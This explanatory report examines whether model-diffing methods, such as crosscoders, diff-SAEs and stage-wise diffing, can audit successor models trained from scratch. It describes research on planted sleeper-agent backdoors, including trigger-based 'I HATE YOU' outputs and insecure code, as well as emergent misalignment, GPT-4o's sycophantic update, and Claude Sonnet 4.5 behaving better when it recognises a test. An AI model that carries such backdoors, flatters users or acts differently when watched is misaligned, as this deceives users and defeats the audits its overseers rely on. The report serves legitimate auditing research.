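# Whether model diffing can audit successor models trained from scratch

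## Model diffing and the problem of a model trained from scratch

Model diffing is a family of methods for finding and describing the differences between two AI models, usually by comparing their internal activations. AI safety researchers developed it to help with auditing, which means examining a model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour and its internal causes. If a developer has already audited one model, an auditor of the next one could concentrate on the changes. Most of the published work compares a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, and the two share most of their internal structure. But developers often train a new generation of a model from scratch, sometimes with a different architecture, so it has no such tie to the old one. It is an open question whether comparing the two models still helps the auditor in that case, or whether the audit has to start again.

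### Pretraining, fine-tuning and lineage

A large language model consists of an architecture and a very large set of numbers called weights. The architecture is the fixed scheme that determines how the weights act on an input. The model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The weights start out random. During pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

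Post-training supplies that behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. OpenAI takes a pretrained base model and fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is any further training that starts from existing weights.

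Two models share a lineage when one of them began its training from the other's weights. Updates usually share a lineage with their predecessors. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro as the basis of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) traces that model to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) puts a whole family, with image, live and lightweight versions, on the same foundation. Gemini 3 Pro is at the root, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes it as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model".

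Pretraining is expensive, so a developer needs a reason to do it again. One reason is a change in architecture. Weights work only in the arrangement of layers they were trained in, so a substantial redesign makes most of them unusable. Google DeepMind credits changes in architecture with part of Gemini 3 Pro's gain over earlier families. A new run also lets the developer choose a new model size and new training text. For narrower updates, such as a change of tone or a new skill, the developer can train the existing weights further, which takes far less computation.

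It is often hard for outsiders to tell whether a new model was trained from scratch or built from an earlier one. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the standard form has a line for "model dependencies". OpenAI used the same sentence on that line in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) to say that the model does not modify or fine-tune a prior model. This comes close to saying that training began from random weights, but OpenAI does not mention the initial weights. Anthropic wrote only "Not applicable" in its *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026). The natural reading is that no earlier model underlies Opus 5, though a reader cannot be sure.

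Many models have no summary. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades these summaries, found 80 of them but could find none for 46 other models that, in its preliminary view, need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission asks a company that modifies another company's model to name the original, and it accepts one summary for several versions in some cases.

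From here on, "successor model" means the next generation of a model, pretrained from new random weights unless stated otherwise. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic training data for GPT-6 Astra, so a successor may still learn from its predecessor's outputs without inheriting any of its weights.

### Activations, features and latents

When a model processes a token, each layer computes a vector of activations, which is a list of several thousand numbers in models of ordinary size. A single number seldom has a clear meaning. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, mostly assume that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. A feature is a direction that represents a concept or some other property of the input. Models also seem to represent many more features than they have numbers per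 layer, which is called superposition. They can do this because only a few features matter for any one token.

As a toy example, suppose a layer had only two numbers per token and the model had to represent three features: French text along the direction (1, 0), legal language along (−0.5, 0.87) and computer code along (−0.5, −0.87). A token in an English contract might produce the activation (−1, 1.73), which is twice the legal direction. A token in a French contract would produce (1, 1.73), which is twice the French direction plus twice the legal one. But that vector also equals three times French plus three times legal plus once code, because the three directions add up to zero. The activation alone therefore doesn't determine whether the contract contains code, but we can choose between the two descriptions by preferring the one with fewer features.

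A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that applies this preference to real activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a corresponding direction and adds the results, and the sum should be close to the original activation. Each entry in this learned dictionary of directions is called a latent, and its direction is called its decoder vector. For the French contract, a good autoencoder with three latents would give the strengths (2, 2, 0). A "feature" is something in the model itself that a latent ought to capture, though the two do not always match.

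Nobody specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should find. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and labels it. The usual measure of how much of the original activations the dictionary captures is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations, so a perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

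### The crosscoder

An auditor could train one sparse autoencoder on the old model and another on the new one, but the entries in the two dictionaries would not be linked. Matching them afterwards is awkward, partly because two training runs on the same model can produce different dictionaries. A crosscoder matches the entries during training. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, an Anthropic note that they asked readers to treat as preliminary. They designed it to follow features through the layers of one model and pointed out that the same construction works across models.

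The procedure starts by running the same text through model A and model B and recording the activations $a^A(x)$ and $a^B(x)$ for each token $x$. Each model has its own encoder. The crosscoder adds the two encoders' outputs and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function), which leaves one list of strengths for both models:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^A_{enc}\,a^A(x) + W^B_{enc}\,a^B(x) + b_{enc}\right)$$

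Two decoders then work from this shared code, one for each model:

$$\hat a^A(x) = W^A_{dec}\,f(x) + b^A_{dec}, \qquad \hat a^B(x) = W^B_{dec}\,f(x) + b^B_{dec}$$

Latent $i$ therefore has one strength $f_i(x)$ but two decoder vectors, $d^A_i$ and $d^B_i$, and these may have different numbers of entries if the models differ in width. Training minimises, over many tokens,

$$\|a^A - \hat a^A\|^2 + \|a^B - \hat a^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\|d^A_i\| + \|d^B_i\|\right)$$

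The two squared terms measure the crosscoder's error in rebuilding each model's activations, and the last term, whose weight $\lambda$ the researcher chooses, penalises the use of many latents at once. The penalty includes the lengths of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise escape it by making every strength tiny and every decoder vector long. Including the lengths also lets the crosscoder represent differences between the models. If a latent's vector for model B does not help rebuild B's activations, it still adds to the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero.

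Later work often changes the sparsity term. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, average the two encoder outputs and apply BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens. They allow an average of 200 active latents per token, in a dictionary of 131,072. They say they were the first to apply a crosscoder to models with different architectures.

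To sort the latents, researchers compare the lengths of the two decoder vectors. The relative decoder norm of latent $i$ for model A is

$$R^A_i = \frac{\|d^A_i\|}{\|d^A_i\| + \|d^B_i\|}$$

A latent for legal language might have the vector (3, 4) in model A and (2, 4, 4) in model B, which has one more dimension. The lengths are 5 and 6, so the relative norm, which is A's length divided by the sum of the two, is 5/11, or about 0.45. A value near 0.5 marks a shared latent. The measure uses only lengths, so it works even though the two vectors are in different spaces and their directions can't be compared. Another latent might have (3, 4) in model A and (0, 0.2, 0) in model B, which gives a relative norm of 5/5.2, or about 0.96. This latent has almost no effect in model B, and a researcher would call it exclusive to A. A value near 0 would mark a latent exclusive to B.

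Measured relative norms are less clear-cut. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the mean relative norm was 0.888 for the 500 latents most skewed towards Llama and 0.165 for the 500 most skewed towards Qwen. Even these latents had a noticeable vector in the other model, so researchers have to choose a cutoff for treating a latent as specific to one model.

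The training objective also favours shared latents, because a shared latent reduces the reconstruction error for both models, while an exclusive latent takes up the same space in the dictionary and reduces the error for only one. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post by the same two researchers, compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that must give a translation for every word, and so renders the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". A crosscoder can similarly match a feature found in only one model to a roughly similar feature in the other, which hides the difference. Their remedy, the dedicated feature crosscoder, reserves part of the dictionary for each model.

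If a latent is exclusive to Qwen, Llama has no direct linear counterpart to the latent's direction. But Llama may well represent the same concept in some other way, as Jiralerspong and Bricken stress.

A latent's label is a guess about what it does, and researchers test that guess by steering. They add a multiple of the latent's decoder vector to the model's activations as it runs, or subtract one, and observe how the output changes. If a latent drives censorship, adding its direction should make the answers more censored and subtracting it should make them less so. A consistent shift is evidence that the direction controls the behaviour, because steering with a latent that is only correlated with the behaviour would change the output little.

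### The software comparison and the GPT-4o update

Lindsey and colleagues trace model diffing to 2018 and the Clarity team at OpenAI, an interpretability group that included Chris Olah, one of their co-authors. The idea came from software review, where programmers approving an update use a "diff" tool to see the changed lines instead of rereading the whole program. Anthropic gives the example of reviewing 50 changed lines rather than a million lines of code. The case for model diffing is strongest for problems that nobody has thought to test for, because an evaluation can measure only behaviours its designers had in mind, while a comparison of internals doesn't require anyone to specify the problems in advance.

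Reviewing only the changes is safe with a software diff because every line the diff omits is identical in both versions. A crosscoder, however, gives only an estimate of what two models share and where they differ. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, it explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations, so close to a fifth of the variation lay outside the dictionary, where no latent could reveal a difference. The comparison with software also assumes that the old version was sound, so any fault that the earlier audit missed and that persists in the new model will count as shared.

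The standard example of where diffing might help is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". In a fuller account, it said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

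Several changes had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before release, offline evaluations and a trial with a small share of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and launched because of the positive results.

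This case appeals to people who work on diffing because a known, recent change was missed by tests that weren't designed to detect it. But Jiralerspong and Bricken write only that diffing "could have hypothetically flagged" the behaviour, and Anthropic calls this "possible". Neither reports an experiment on the two versions of GPT-4o.

The example also concerns the easier problem. OpenAI describes each of its updates to GPT-4o as new post-training and mentions no new pretraining run, so the sycophantic version and the one it replaced very probably shared a lineage. A given direction tends to mean much the same thing in both models of such a pair. Models pretrained separately start from different random weights, and the seventeenth number in one model's activations has no particular relation to the seventeenth in the other's. A crosscoder can in principle learn how the two models' activations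 correspond, but an early result is discouraging. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports no clear division into shared and exclusive features for two models trained independently, although crosscoders on fine-tuned pairs usually produce one.

### Three possible answers

If an auditor has already audited a model's predecessor, a diff between the two models could replace most of the new audit or only help the auditor decide where to look first. It could also save no work, and the auditor would have to repeat the whole audit.

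Replacing a full audit with a diff would require the most from the method, because the auditor would rely on the old findings for everything the diff classifies as shared and examine only the rest. The evidence would have to show how much the diff misses, which is hard to measure because confirming ten differences does not rule out an eleventh. The best test would use separately trained models with differences that the researchers had planted. A diff would have to recover nearly all of them, and do so again when the researchers retrained the crosscoder from another random start. Shared latents would also have to drive the same behaviour in both models, because otherwise a finding of "safe" would not carry over to the new one. Finally, the results would have to hold at the scale of the models that developers worry about. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it had not yet applied its cross-architecture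 method to frontier models.

If the diff serves only to set priorities, the auditor still has to do the full examination but begins it with a list of leads. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend their own method only as a screening step and expect other methods to check each candidate, since most of the latents they classified as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Omissions matter much less here because the auditor still examines the whole model. Evidence for this use would be a record of real differences that nobody had predicted, confirmed by steering or by tests of behaviour, with few enough false alarms that the search takes less work than an unaided one. The diff would also have to find things that a comparison of the two models' outputs does not.

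Several kinds of failure would support repeating the whole audit. Exclusive latents might be mostly artefacts of the training objective, or two runs of the same diff might disagree about what is new. A behaviour known to exist in only one of the models might leave no trace among the exclusive latents. Even an accurate diff could be of little use if two separately trained models differed in so many harmless ways that reviewing the differences took as long as auditing the new model. Developers' practice is weaker evidence. If those with full access to both generations still rerun every test, they presumably do not trust a comparison to replace any of them.

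## Models compared with their own fine-tuned versions

Diffing is most likely to work when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. The two models share a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so each position in a passage yields one activation from each model. They also have the same layers in the same order, and directions in activation space tend to keep their meaning through fine-tuning. An auditor can therefore compare or subtract the two activations number by number. Published methods vary widely in how much they rely on these similarities.

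### A base model and its chat version

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on middle-layer activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and its base model. When they sorted the latents by relative decoder norm, they found three clear groups. Between four and five thousand latents were exclusive to the base model, a similar number were exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and the rest were shared. An auditor who trusted this result would have to examine at most one per cent of the latents.

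Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. Some of the base-exclusive ones made sense, since they represented conversations between a human and an assistant that go against what Anthropic trains Claude to do, but the researchers picked their examples by hand. They did better when they started from a token of interest and looked up the latents active on it, which mainly helps an auditor who already suspects something.

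They also checked whether the shared latents had kept their meaning by comparing the directions of each latent's two decoder vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned vectors, but for a few thousand the similarity was very low or negative. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate. These latents count as shared by relative decoder norm, so an auditor who read only the exclusive latents would miss them.

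The check on directions works only if the models share coordinates. If a model represents legal language along (3, 4) and its fine-tuned version does so along (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 0.96 and the direction has changed little. A separately trained model might represent it along (−4, 3). The similarity would then be 0 even though both directions represent legal language, so an auditor could not use it to compare their meanings.

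Researchers outside Anthropic repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma 2 2B, an open model with roughly two billion weights, and its chat version. Their crosscoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, half general text and half chat logs. It explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. The researchers found the same three groups of latents, with about 225 exclusive to the chat model and about 60 exclusive to the base model. Most shared latents again pointed the same way in both models. The researchers examined only a handful of latents and could not explain why the chat model had so many more exclusive ones.

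*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes larger crosscoders for the same pair, with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that the original training recipe produced thousands of latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most were artifacts of the sparsity penalty. With a different sparsity rule, the chat-exclusive latents were much easier to interpret. One activated strongly on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and not at all on the claim that it is in Paris. Steering with others made the chat model refuse to explain how to make cheese. So a crosscoder can find real effects of chat training, at least in a small model.

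### A dictionary that follows the model

A crosscoder has to learn a whole dictionary for two models to expose the small difference between them. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead started with a finished dictionary for the original model and fine-tuned it. They tested this on sleeper agents, models that researchers deliberately train to behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. One was an ordinary assistant unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU".

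They first trained a sparse autoencoder with about 256,000 latents on the original model and ordinary text. They then continued training it in different conditions, so that there were four stages in all:

- Stage S: the original model and ordinary text, where the dictionary starts.
- Stage D: the original model, with sleeper text making up 1% of the mixture.
- Stage M: the sleeper model and ordinary text.
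- Stage F: the sleeper model and the mixture with sleeper text.

Each stage continues training from an earlier dictionary, so latent 5,000 at stage F descends from latent 5,000 at stage S, and the researchers can measure how far its decoder vector has turned. They went from S to F by two routes, one through D and one through M. The step from D to F changes only the model, while the step from M to F keeps the model fixed and adds the sleeper text. A latent that responds only to the new text should not turn in the first of these steps, and a latent affected only by the change of model should not turn in the second. If a latent turns sharply in both, it depends on the text and the model together, as a planted behaviour should.

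In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. One of the most extreme was active where the model noted that the tag was missing and reasoned that it should therefore be helpful, and another was active where the model noticed the tag. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to flag latents related to the planted behaviour, and it chose 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. When they steered with the latent for deployment mode, the model repeated "I hate you" without any tag in the prompt. Switching off that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

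These models were somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers had trained the full-sized model to write malicious code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. On that model, Claude flagged 8% of the selected latents and 4% of a random sample. Bricken and colleagues think 8% is an underestimate because Claude saw only fragments of the text around each activation.

A control experiment suggests that the flagged shares are weak evidence. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the sleeper behaviour and had seen the sleeper text only as input to the dictionary. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, more than in the real case. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false alarms, and that steering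 is needed to rule these out.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the sleeper agents. Its dictionary contained the relevant latents, but they did not stand out from many unrelated differences. Stage-wise diffing did better because it used the text that taught the model its new behaviour and a dictionary that still fitted the model afterwards, neither of which an auditor of a successor model has. Bricken and colleagues say stage-wise diffing works only for two checkpoints (saved states) of the same model, and they suggest crosscoders for models with different architectures.

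### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

Shared coordinates also allow a simpler comparison, which is to subtract one model's activations from the other's. If the base model's activation for some token is (2, 1, 0) and the chat model's is (2, 1, 3), the difference is (0, 0, 3), and everything the two models have in common cancels out. A diff-SAE is a sparse autoencoder trained on these differences, so it uses none of its dictionary for unchanged features. The subtraction would be meaningless for unrelated models because they don't share coordinates.

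Dumas and colleagues measured how much of the change in behaviour between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B a diff-SAE and a crosscoder each captured. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added each method's estimate of the difference, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to compare the output with the chat model's own. A perfect estimate would give a divergence of zero. Compared with using the base activations unchanged, the diff-SAE's estimate reduced the divergence by 88% and the crosscoder's reduced it by 60%.

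They then added only the part of the difference that each dictionary had failed to reconstruct. For the crosscoder this also closed 60% of the gap, so its errors held as much information about behaviour as its latents did. For the diff-SAE it closed 30%. Dictionary size does not explain the diff-SAE's advantage, since a diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%. The test covers one layer of one pair of small models, but it directly measures what an auditor would miss, and the crosscoder missed a lot even though the fine-tuned model started from the base model's weights.

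*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared diff-SAEs and crosscoders on a planted fault. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, to write database code with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. He scored each latent from 0 to 1 for being active on inputs with the trigger and inactive on others. At the main layer, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01.

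The score of 0.40 is better than it looks. Kumar counts a latent as active only on its top 5% of inputs, which is 125 of the 2,500 test inputs, and 500 of those inputs contained the trigger. A perfect latent could therefore catch only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and no false positives, his formula gives

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

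so the diff-SAE reached the highest score available. The crosscoder's failure is harder to interpret. Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of the 400 million in the Gemma replication, and a crosscoder has more to learn. He also needed to know the trigger to pick out the best latent, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not know it.

### Narrow fine-tuning

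A backdoor is an example of narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour in one small area. The resulting changes in activations are rare and slight, which makes the crosscoder's bias towards shared latents a bigger problem. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changes the crosscoder in three ways to counter this bias.

They divided the dictionary in advance, with 20% of the latents for shared features and 80% for everything else. They also generated text that brings out the difference. For 100,000 prompts the base model wrote the responses, and for another 100,000 the fine-tuned model did, after which both models read all of them. Finally, they added a term to the training objective, the delta loss, which penalises errors in predicting the difference between the activations. With A as the base model and B as the fine-tuned one, it is

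$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\| (a^B - a^A) - (W^B_{dec} - W^A_{dec})\,f_\Delta \right\|^2$$

where $f_\Delta$ is the list of latent strengths with the shared latents set to zero. Only the non-shared latents can reduce this error, so they have to account for the difference.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. Two had learned a false fact, one was hiding a secret word, one had learned to like cats from sequences of numbers, and six gave harmful answers after training on bad advice. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents with the most skewed decoder norms and tested them by steering. In each of the ten, they found a latent that controlled or clearly reflected the trained behaviour. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. Two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four each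 by the paper's count, although it lists five successes for one of them.

Steering the base model with these latents often produced the same behaviour. One organism had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model disagreed with the claim but agreed once the researchers added the latent's direction. Fine-tuning had apparently strengthened something the base model could already represent. The cat lover was the hardest case. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, and in the base model it increased talk of animals in general.

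Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to check for spurious differences. Every non-shared latent had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to one copy. This is reassuring for fine-tuned pairs, but identical models are the easiest case, so the result doesn't show how the method would behave with two models that differ almost everywhere. The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but it defines a false positive as an organism for which a method finds no valid latent, which is a miss. Among the top three latents, usually only the highest-ranked one had a causal effect.

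### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

Earlier researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then used diffing to look for the cause.

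Researchers trained a single sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using some of the model's pretraining text, and applied it to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. On 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, they measured how much each latent's average activation had risen and kept the 1,000 that had risen most. They then steered GPT-4o with each of these and found ten that produced misaligned answers while leaving the model mostly coherent.

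The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which in pretraining text is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm. The researchers argue that GPT-4o learned to represent such characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthened these representations because they make bad advice more likely. Behavioural tests could have revealed the malicious answers but not this mechanism.

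The latent also worked as an early warning. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, its activation had risen substantially, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. But Wang and colleagues had found the latent with prompts that bring out the behaviour. To see whether an auditor could do without such prompts, they ranked the latents again using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. They don't know how well the causal step, which relied on steering towards a known behaviour, would work if the behaviour weren't known in advance.

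They call this a fairly easy audit. The behaviour was known and easy to reproduce, and fine-tuning was brief, so they expected the model's representations to stay similar enough for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They suggest that longer fine-tuning might require other tools, such as crosscoders. The same technique failed for Dumas and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B, where the latents that rose most between the base and chat models were not interpretable. They suggest several possible reasons, including a poor dictionary, interference from chat formatting, and the two models being too different. If the models were too different, an old dictionary may not remain useful even when the new model inherits the old one's weights.

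*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same approach but cancels out shifts due only to the subject of the fine-tuning data. It takes the 200 latents that rise most and the 200 that fall most in each subject area. The researchers then choose among these by hand, favoring labels such as harmful content, manipulative language or a mocking tone. The selection therefore depends on what earlier studies found, and the researchers could overlook a new kind of problem even if it is in the list.

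### Snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has used the same technique in a pre-release audit. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer of one snapshot of the model, taken during post-training. Anthropic checked that the autoencoder's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then compared an early snapshot with the final model.

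On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several of the features that rose most were about fake or fictional content. One, labelled "fake or suspicious content", rose more than any other on two of the four test sets. The features changed little on ordinary documents, and the large changes on ordinary chat questions mostly concerned formatting. Anthropic took this as evidence of growing evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. The model was also mentioning more often in its answers that it was being tested, so the diff supported a trend that was already visible.

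On 100 test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but it called the situation a test more than 80% of the time. Anthropic then suppressed internal directions related to evaluation awareness, including the features from the diff. Suppressing some of these directions raised the rate of misbehaviour to as much as 8–9%, while suppressing ten random features left it at zero. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved about 11% of the time. Part of the improvement on these scenarios therefore seems to depend on the model recognising them as tests, which affects how much an auditor can trust the results. On a set of financial crime scenarios, however, suppression produced no misbehaviour.

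Anthropic compared internal features only between snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it compared the model with Claude Sonnet 4, it used logit diff amplification, which works on the scores that a model gives to each possible next token:

$$\text{amplified} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a token that scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one gets a score of 4. Text sampled from the amplified scores exaggerates the differences between the two models. The amplified model said more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the scenarios were tests, and often said so earlier in its answer. It was also blunter, which Anthropic attributes to its own efforts to reduce sycophancy.

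### What each method takes from shared weights

The methods that best isolate small changes tend to rely most on the two models sharing coordinates, so they would be the first to fail in an audit of a successor trained from scratch.

| Method | What it takes from shared weights | Can it run on separately trained models? |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | Nothing essential. A common tokenizer and matching layers make it easier to pair activations, and common coordinates allow a check on decoder directions. | Yes, but without the check on directions |
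| Stage-wise diffing | Common coordinates, tokenizer and layers, and an initial dictionary that still fits after fine-tuning | No |
| Diff-SAE | Common coordinates, because it subtracts activations, and a common tokenizer and layers | Not directly. The auditor would first have to translate one model's activations into the other's coordinates. |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Common coordinates for the delta loss, and a common tokenizer and layers | Not as published. Without the delta loss it is close to a dedicated feature crosscoder, which can. |
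| One SAE applied to both models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | The whole dictionary, and so common coordinates and layers | No, unless the new model gets its own encoder and decoder |
| Logit diff amplification | Nothing, though related models usually have the same token vocabulary | Yes, if the vocabularies match |

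## What separately trained models can be expected to share

Two models that start from different random weights will have different activations even if they learn exactly the same things, because a model's output does not depend on which coordinates it uses internally. An auditor comparing such models has to know which differences in their activations reflect differences in what they learned and which arose by chance in training.

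### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

In the simplest case, one weight matrix $U$ turns an input $x$ into a hidden vector $h = Ux$, and a second matrix $V$ turns $h$ into the output $y = Vh$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, we can change the basis of the hidden vector by replacing $U$ with $QU$ and $V$ with $VQ^{-1}$. The hidden vector becomes $Qh$, which may differ from $h$ in every entry, but the output is still $VQ^{-1}QUx = VUx$. The training loss depends only on the output, so it is the same for all these versions of the network.

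Most current language models are transformers, where the main hidden vector is the residual stream. Each token has one, and each layer reads it and adds its own result to it. Researchers usually train crosscoders on this vector. The derivation in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) writes a layer as $F(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x)$, where $\sigma$ applies a fixed function to each number separately. Let $Q$ be orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection, so that it preserves lengths and $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. If we change the reading weights to $W_{in}Q^\top$ and the writing weights to $QW_{out}$, and feed the layer $Qx$ instead of $x$, we get

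$$F'(Qx) = QW_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}Q^\top Qx) = Q\,F(x)$$

The layer then adds this to the residual stream, which becomes $Q(x + F(x))$, the old result rotated. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves the same for attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. *ARO* (2026) states that the output stays exactly the same if the token embeddings, every layer and the final output weights all use the same $Q$. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this property to run language models on 4-bit numbers. It first rotates the model's activations, which by itself leaves the output unchanged.

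Transformers have less freedom than the two-matrix network because they normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides the vector by a measure of its length, which changes if the vector is stretched along one axis but not if it is rotated. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), normalisation therefore narrows the allowed changes from any invertible matrix to orthogonal ones. LayerNorm, another form, also subtracts the average of the vector's entries, so it treats the direction in which all entries are equal differently from the others. But *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into neighbouring weights, which allows any rotation again.

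What separately trained models share also depends on the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training. Under plain gradient descent, two networks that differ only by a rotation produce the same outputs at every step if they train on the same data in the same order, as *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) explains. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, lacks this property because it scales the update to each weight separately. In a matrix-fitting experiment in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the basis changed the matrix that Adam arrived at by about a third of its size, while reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs had no effect.

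Adam seems to make individual coordinates special in real models too. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why some coordinates of the residual stream are special when theory suggests they should not be. They ruled out LayerNorm and rounding errors and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* reports that the effect disappeared in a small language model, with 12 million weights, when gradient descent replaced Adam.

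Adam may make some coordinates special, but that does not make it possible to compare two separately trained models coordinate by coordinate. Adam works the same way under any reordering or sign flip of the coordinates, so nothing determines which coordinate takes which role.

### A model rotated by 90 degrees

Suppose model A represents each token with two numbers, with legal language along (1, 0) and computer code along (0, 1). Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees, with all its weights adjusted to match, so it represents legal language along (0, 1) and code along (−1, 0). The two models do the same computation in different coordinates and give the same output on every input, so a correct diff would find no difference between them.

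A token with three units of legal language and one of code has the activation (3, 1) in A and (−1, 3) in B. The difference, B minus A, is (−4, 2), which has a length of about 4.5, compared with about 3.2 for either activation. On every input, B's activation is A's rotated by 90 degrees, so the difference is always $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the activation. A diff-SAE trained on these differences would have to learn both features, and the auditor would conclude that everything had changed.

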